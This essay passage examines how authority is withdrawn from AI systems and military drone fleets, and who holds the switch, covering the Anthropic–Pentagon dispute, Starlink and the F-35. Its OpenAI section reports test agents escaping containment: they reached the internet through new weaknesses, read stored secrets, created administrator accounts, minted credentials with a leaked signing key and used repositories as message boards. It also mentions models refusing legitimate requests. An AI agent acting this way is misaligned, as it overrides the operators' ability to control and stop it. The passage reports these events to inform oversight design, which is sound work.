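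Checking permissions with a central service works in an office, but a jammed drone cannot reach one. The lease is a compromise for such machines because it lets them act on a permission that is at most a few hours old. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Pentagon's Agent Network, which scans intelligence systems to give commanders targeting options, is hard to reconcile with that advice, even though the NSA, one of those partners, is part of the Pentagon.

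### How OpenAI contained its agents

OpenAI had to withdraw its agents' authority twice in July 2026. After the outage early that month, it revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they had used and removed the shared login from new tests. Agents reached the internet through another weakness within about a day of the tests restarting.

The second attempt began with an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders started stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account. Some had found the key that signs administrator credentials, which earlier agents had left in a readable place, so they could make a new credential whenever they needed one. Cancelling credentials does not stop an agent that can issue its own, so the owner has to replace the signing key.

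On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that served as message boards, and blocked the test from running. They also rebuilt the compromised systems and at first denied the research workloads any outbound network access. By 23 July staff reported that everything using that family of models had shut down. According to OpenAI's technical report, they later found one more version, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. For a software fleet, P therefore lasts until someone finds the last copy, which in this case took ten days from the alert.

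OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also building a system to end tests automatically if the people on call do not answer. Stopping by default puts an upper limit on H, as a lease does on P. This is still the company's plan, and nobody outside the company has published a test of it.

### Partial withdrawal and restoring authority

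Grounding the whole fleet stops all its work, so people hesitate to order it. The ministry could instead put only the junction off limits, cut the fleet's link to the artillery, or require a person to approve each tasking. A mistaken order of this kind does little harm, so a more junior officer can give it, which shortens H. The discussion might take five minutes instead of two hours, because it would concern one road rather than 40 drones.

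Withdrawing only part of a system's authority works when the ministry knows what went wrong. Restoring the box is enough if the brigade redrew it. But if the planning model has learned to look for ways around its limits, it can still find another route after one is closed, as OpenAI discovered within days of its first repair. When the cause is unknown, the ministry should withdraw more authority than it thinks necessary and restore it in stages.

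A drone whose lease has lapsed should not regain authority automatically when it reconnects. It should first hand over its stored logs, receive the order now in force and replace any credentials that may have leaked. OpenAI is bringing its models back one workload at a time, with restrictions on each, and did not automatically clear lower-risk cyber tests.

The ministry also needs a test for whether the fault is gone. It could let five drones fly 150 taskings, which takes six days, and review every one. If no more than four are out of scope, it restores the other 35. A fleet still at the 6 percent rate would pass about one time in 20. A healthy fleet at 2 percent would fail about one time in five, so the ministry should expect to ground some good drones for another week. A commander who needs them at the crossing will object, so the test works only if someone else has the power to waive it.

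## Who holds the power to switch a system off

A ministry can withdraw authority from a fleet only if it controls the means of stopping the fleet, and a company may hold that control. A vendor that can disable a system can halt a dangerous fault that only its engineers understand, or stop a government from using the system illegally. It can also leave soldiers without the system during a battle because of a mistake, a commercial dispute or its managers' dislike of the operation.

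### Where to put the switch

| Who holds it | Advantage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Knows the model's faults, including those that other customers report | Cannot see the battle, may act for commercial or political reasons, and gives a hacker one place to attack every customer |
| Field commander | Sees the danger first and can act in seconds | Wants to finish the mission, so may leave a faulty system running |
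| Central government | Answers for the fleet and can weigh one mission against another | Is far away, may be slow, and may itself be misusing the system |
| Two parties jointly | Neither can stop the system alone out of malice or error | One may be asleep, out of contact or holding out for a concession |

Suppose that in an emergency each possible holder orders a stop within ten minutes 90 percent of the time, and that each orders an unnecessary stop on 1 percent of quiet nights. If they act independently, the results depend heavily on how many of them have to agree:

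| Rule | Emergencies stopped within ten minutes | Quiet nights with an unnecessary stop |
|---|---|---|
| One holder decides | 90% | 1% |
| Two holders must agree | 81% | 0.01% |
| Either of two can act alone | 99% | 2% |
| Any two of three must agree | 97% | 0.03% |

The last rule is practical because a secret key can be split so that any chosen number of holders can reconstruct it, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. But the table makes joint control look better than it is, because real holders are not independent. If the vendor reports a fault that officials cannot check, the officials will either trust the vendor or do nothing, so requiring their signature adds little.

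The number of parties who must agree can also depend on the order. In the invented fleet, the vendor, the brigade or the ministry could each suspend messages to the artillery battery, since that is easy to reverse, but grounding the drones would require two of them to agree. Restoring authority should also require two, so that a brigade in a hurry cannot overrule a warning by itself.

### The quarrel over two restrictions

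Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over what the military could use its model, Claude, for, and grew to include who could stop the model working. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

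In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its own restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had written surveillance law before AI changed what was possible. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

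A contract term that allows any lawful use leaves the law as the only limit, and the government can change some of the relevant rules by itself. Directive 3000.09 bans no category of autonomous weapon, so the word "lawful" would not have excluded the use that Anthropic considered unsafe. But a list of forbidden uses also has a weakness, because someone has to decide whether a particular operation falls under it.

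That became a pressing issue in January, when US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later declared that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to another Pentagon software supplier. Lin's order does not name the operation, but RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic entered into the court record press articles that identified it as Maduro's capture.

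The record in California does not show whether the executive doubted the operation's legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the work. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop Claude's use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Defence officials still questioned whether they could rely on Claude during operations.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

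At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this ban. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

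### What Anthropic could still control after delivery

Michael had set out the case for the designation in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic answered with evidence that the government did not rebut. Once Anthropic has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, it cannot access, alter or shut down that model. The model does not change by itself, and to change anything Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. Anthropic also cannot see what users type, so it could not find out whether the Pentagon was keeping to the terms. The Northern District of California order describes the two restrictions as purely contractual, because Anthropic has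 no technical means of enforcing them.

According to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*, Anthropic's lawyers accused Hegseth of abandoning his claim about control after delivery and arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future model that the department's tests might not catch.

The new argument is stronger, because even tens of thousands of clean trials could miss a refusal that appears only in a rare situation. In 2025, Claude had also refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Nothing in the record suggests malice. But every vendor's models are hard to test in this way, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black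 box" model.

Michael also said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, an urgent mission could have depended on whether someone at the company answered the call.

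### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, a procurement-review statute sends challenges to designations under the broader law directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation before Lin in California.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
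|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |

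Lin held that section 3252 is about covert attacks, so it does not cover a company that openly insists on its contract terms. She also found that the department had broken its own procedure. Regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. Lin also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process.

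In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation under section 4713. Katsas accepted that the company acts with "noble intentions" but concluded that its reasons do not matter under this law.

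Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that at the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and had asked whether there was any evidence that Anthropic was a bad actor.

The majority in the Washington case looked at how Anthropic designs Claude, so the evidence about delivered models did not decide the case. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Claude's design would keep it from tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. Anthropic cannot alter a delivered model, but it trains every replacement, so a department that wants the newer model has to accept the results of that training.

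The appeals court held that the rulings can coexist because the statutes differ. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because only the statute she applied required a bad motive, according to an Associated Press report published by ETV Bharat (*US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The difference in statutes does less to reconcile the constitutional findings. Lin found retaliation and an unfair process. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and that the company had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

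For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases. The court had not announced a decision by then.

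### Whose argument is stronger

The Pentagon's best argument is that troops cannot plan around a refusal they first learn about in battle. Katsas took this seriously, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates this uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument for government control, since voters can remove a president but not a company's managers.

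Anthropic can reply that it stated its two restrictions openly. A buyer who dislikes them can choose another model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The maker may also know better than the buyer where a model fails. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority's reading would presumptively cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This objection is serious because AI vendors commonly train their models to refuse some requests.

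The Pentagon has good reason to avoid a model whose limits it rejects, and Lin agreed that it may choose its vendors. It is harder to show that the department needed a designation to avoid the model. The department argued in court that ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Claude out of its subcontractors' products. This is a real concern in a long supply chain, but Michael's memo did not mention it, and Lin pointed to existing rules that restrict the use of subcontractors.

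The public would get little protection against misuse whichever side won. Under Anthropic's terms, the government promises not to do two things, but the company cannot check whether it keeps that promise. Under an all-lawful-uses term, the government decides what is lawful unless a court or Congress intervenes, and neither can act on classified work it does not know about.

### NSPM-11 and a defect found at night

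NSPM-11, the June memorandum that also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, is meant to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the government relies on unless the government knows and approves (section 2(c)). Section 3(b) orders an end to contracts with repeat offenders, though officials can grant waivers of up to a year.

The rule covers what a company can do, so a vendor that keeps a remote switch cannot comply by promising not to use it. A model that runs on the vendor's own servers is the hardest case, because the vendor can replace it overnight. Claude Gov, as the California order describes it, would probably satisfy the rule once delivered. The rule would help less in deciding whether a company may, before delivery, train a model to refuse a task, which was the main issue in Washington.

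A waiver allows for the possibility that the government depends on a company it wants to dismiss, as the State Department depended on Blackwater. But if the vendor replaces its model every month, a one-year waiver could cover 12 different models.

The approval requirement causes the most difficulty in an emergency. Suppose the vendor of the fleet's image model discovers at 2 a.m. that its latest update labels half of all ambulances as military vehicles. The artillery battery fires at targets the fleet reports, and two ambulances an hour use the crossing. The official who can approve a change starts work at 8 a.m., and by then the fleet will have reported about six ambulances as targets.

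If the vendor disables the model at once, it breaks the rule and may leave the brigade blind while the enemy crosses the river. If it waits, people may die because of a fault it knew about. Its best first step is to warn the brigade, which can then have a person check every reported vehicle. A warning changes nothing in the system, so it needs no approval, and it does little harm if the vendor is wrong.

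The vendor may not know whom to warn, because it cannot see which units depend on its model. The ministry would have to keep a list of every unit using each version and keep someone on duty at all hours to pass on warnings.

The threat of termination may also lead a vendor that has made one unapproved emergency repair to hesitate over the next, or to describe a serious defect as minor so that it can fix it without asking. The contract should therefore define what counts as a material change and treat an honest emergency stop differently from an attempt to influence an operation.

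### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is an example of a system that its vendor can switch off. Elon Musk's company SpaceX owns the satellite network, and Ukraine's army relies on it for communications and some of its drones. In September 2022, Ukraine wanted to use it to guide explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea.

Elon Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that he had told engineers to turn the coverage off, but Isaacson later corrected this because it was already off when Ukraine made the request.

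The refusal over Crimea is well established, but a more serious claim is disputed. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown in parts of Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. According to its unnamed sources, at least 100 terminals went offline and troops lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

This power has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government allowed only registered terminals to connect, which blocked the ones Russian troops were using. A network that nobody could switch off would have kept serving both armies.

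The Pentagon found a partial remedy in 2023 by buying Starlink service for Ukraine. The New York Times reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. This moved some decisions from Musk to the Pentagon, so Ukraine then depended on a foreign government as well as a foreign company.

### The F-35 and control by withholding

In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, politicians and commentators in allied countries asked whether it could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office replied that the aircraft has no kill switch, and the head of Belgium's armed forces said it is not remote-controlled. Nobody has published evidence of such a switch.

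Allies still depend on outside support for their F-35s. The aircraft uses mission data files to recognise enemy radars, and most foreign buyers rely on American facilities to update those files. They also need software support and spare parts from a shared international supply. Without this support, an allied air force could still fly its F-35s at first, but they would become less effective against new threats, and fewer would be fit to fly as parts wore out.

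Washington has also withheld the aircraft themselves. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles and did not deliver the jets Turkey had ordered. Israel, by contrast, negotiated the right to add its own systems and do more of its own maintenance.

A delivered Claude model creates a similar kind of dependence. Anthropic cannot turn the model off, but it can decline to supply a successor, and the old model will fall behind as enemies adapt. A search for hidden switches would not reveal this dependence.

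### Several vendors, local copies and emergency procedures

Buying from several vendors limits the damage when one refuses or fails. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others to choose from, yet the department allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude. A backup model helps in an emergency only if the military has already tested it, connected it to the same data and trained people to use it. Two vendors can also fail at the same time if they rent computers from the same cloud company.

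A government can hold its own copies of a model and its own keys, as the Pentagon already does to some extent with Claude Gov. The copies should include the last approved version, so the military can go back to it if an update goes wrong. For a model that runs on the vendor's servers, the contract could place a copy with a third party, which would release it if the vendor went bankrupt or withdrew.

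A local copy has drawbacks. Its faults remain until someone replaces it, and the vendor will find fewer of them if it cannot see how the copy behaves. The copy also gives spies another place to steal the model from. And if the government holds every key, no outsider can stop it from misusing the system. An inspector or a court with access to the logs could check that power without being able to halt a battle.

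Emergency procedures are the cheapest of these remedies, and they could resolve the problem at 2 a.m. For the invented fleet, the ministry and the vendor could agree on the following before the mission:

- The vendor calls a duty officer who is available day and night.
- If nobody answers within ten minutes, the vendor may suspend the fleet's messages to the artillery for one hour. The drones keep flying and the brigade keeps its pictures.
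- The brigade can restore the messages sooner if the ministry's duty officer agrees and a person checks each report.
- The vendor gives its reasons in writing the next day, and both sides keep the record.

With a ten-minute limit, the expected number of ambulances reported before the suspension falls from six to about 0.2. The government would have approved the suspension in advance, which should satisfy NSPM-11 as long as the software allows the vendor to do nothing else. Like any stop command, the vendor's order would need a cryptographic signature.

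A vendor could still abuse the procedure by presenting a political objection as a defect. The ministry could check for this by reading the written reasons, and applying section 3(b) would be a suitable penalty for a company that did it repeatedly. The two sides should also rehearse the call at night, because the procedure would fail if nobody answered the telephone.
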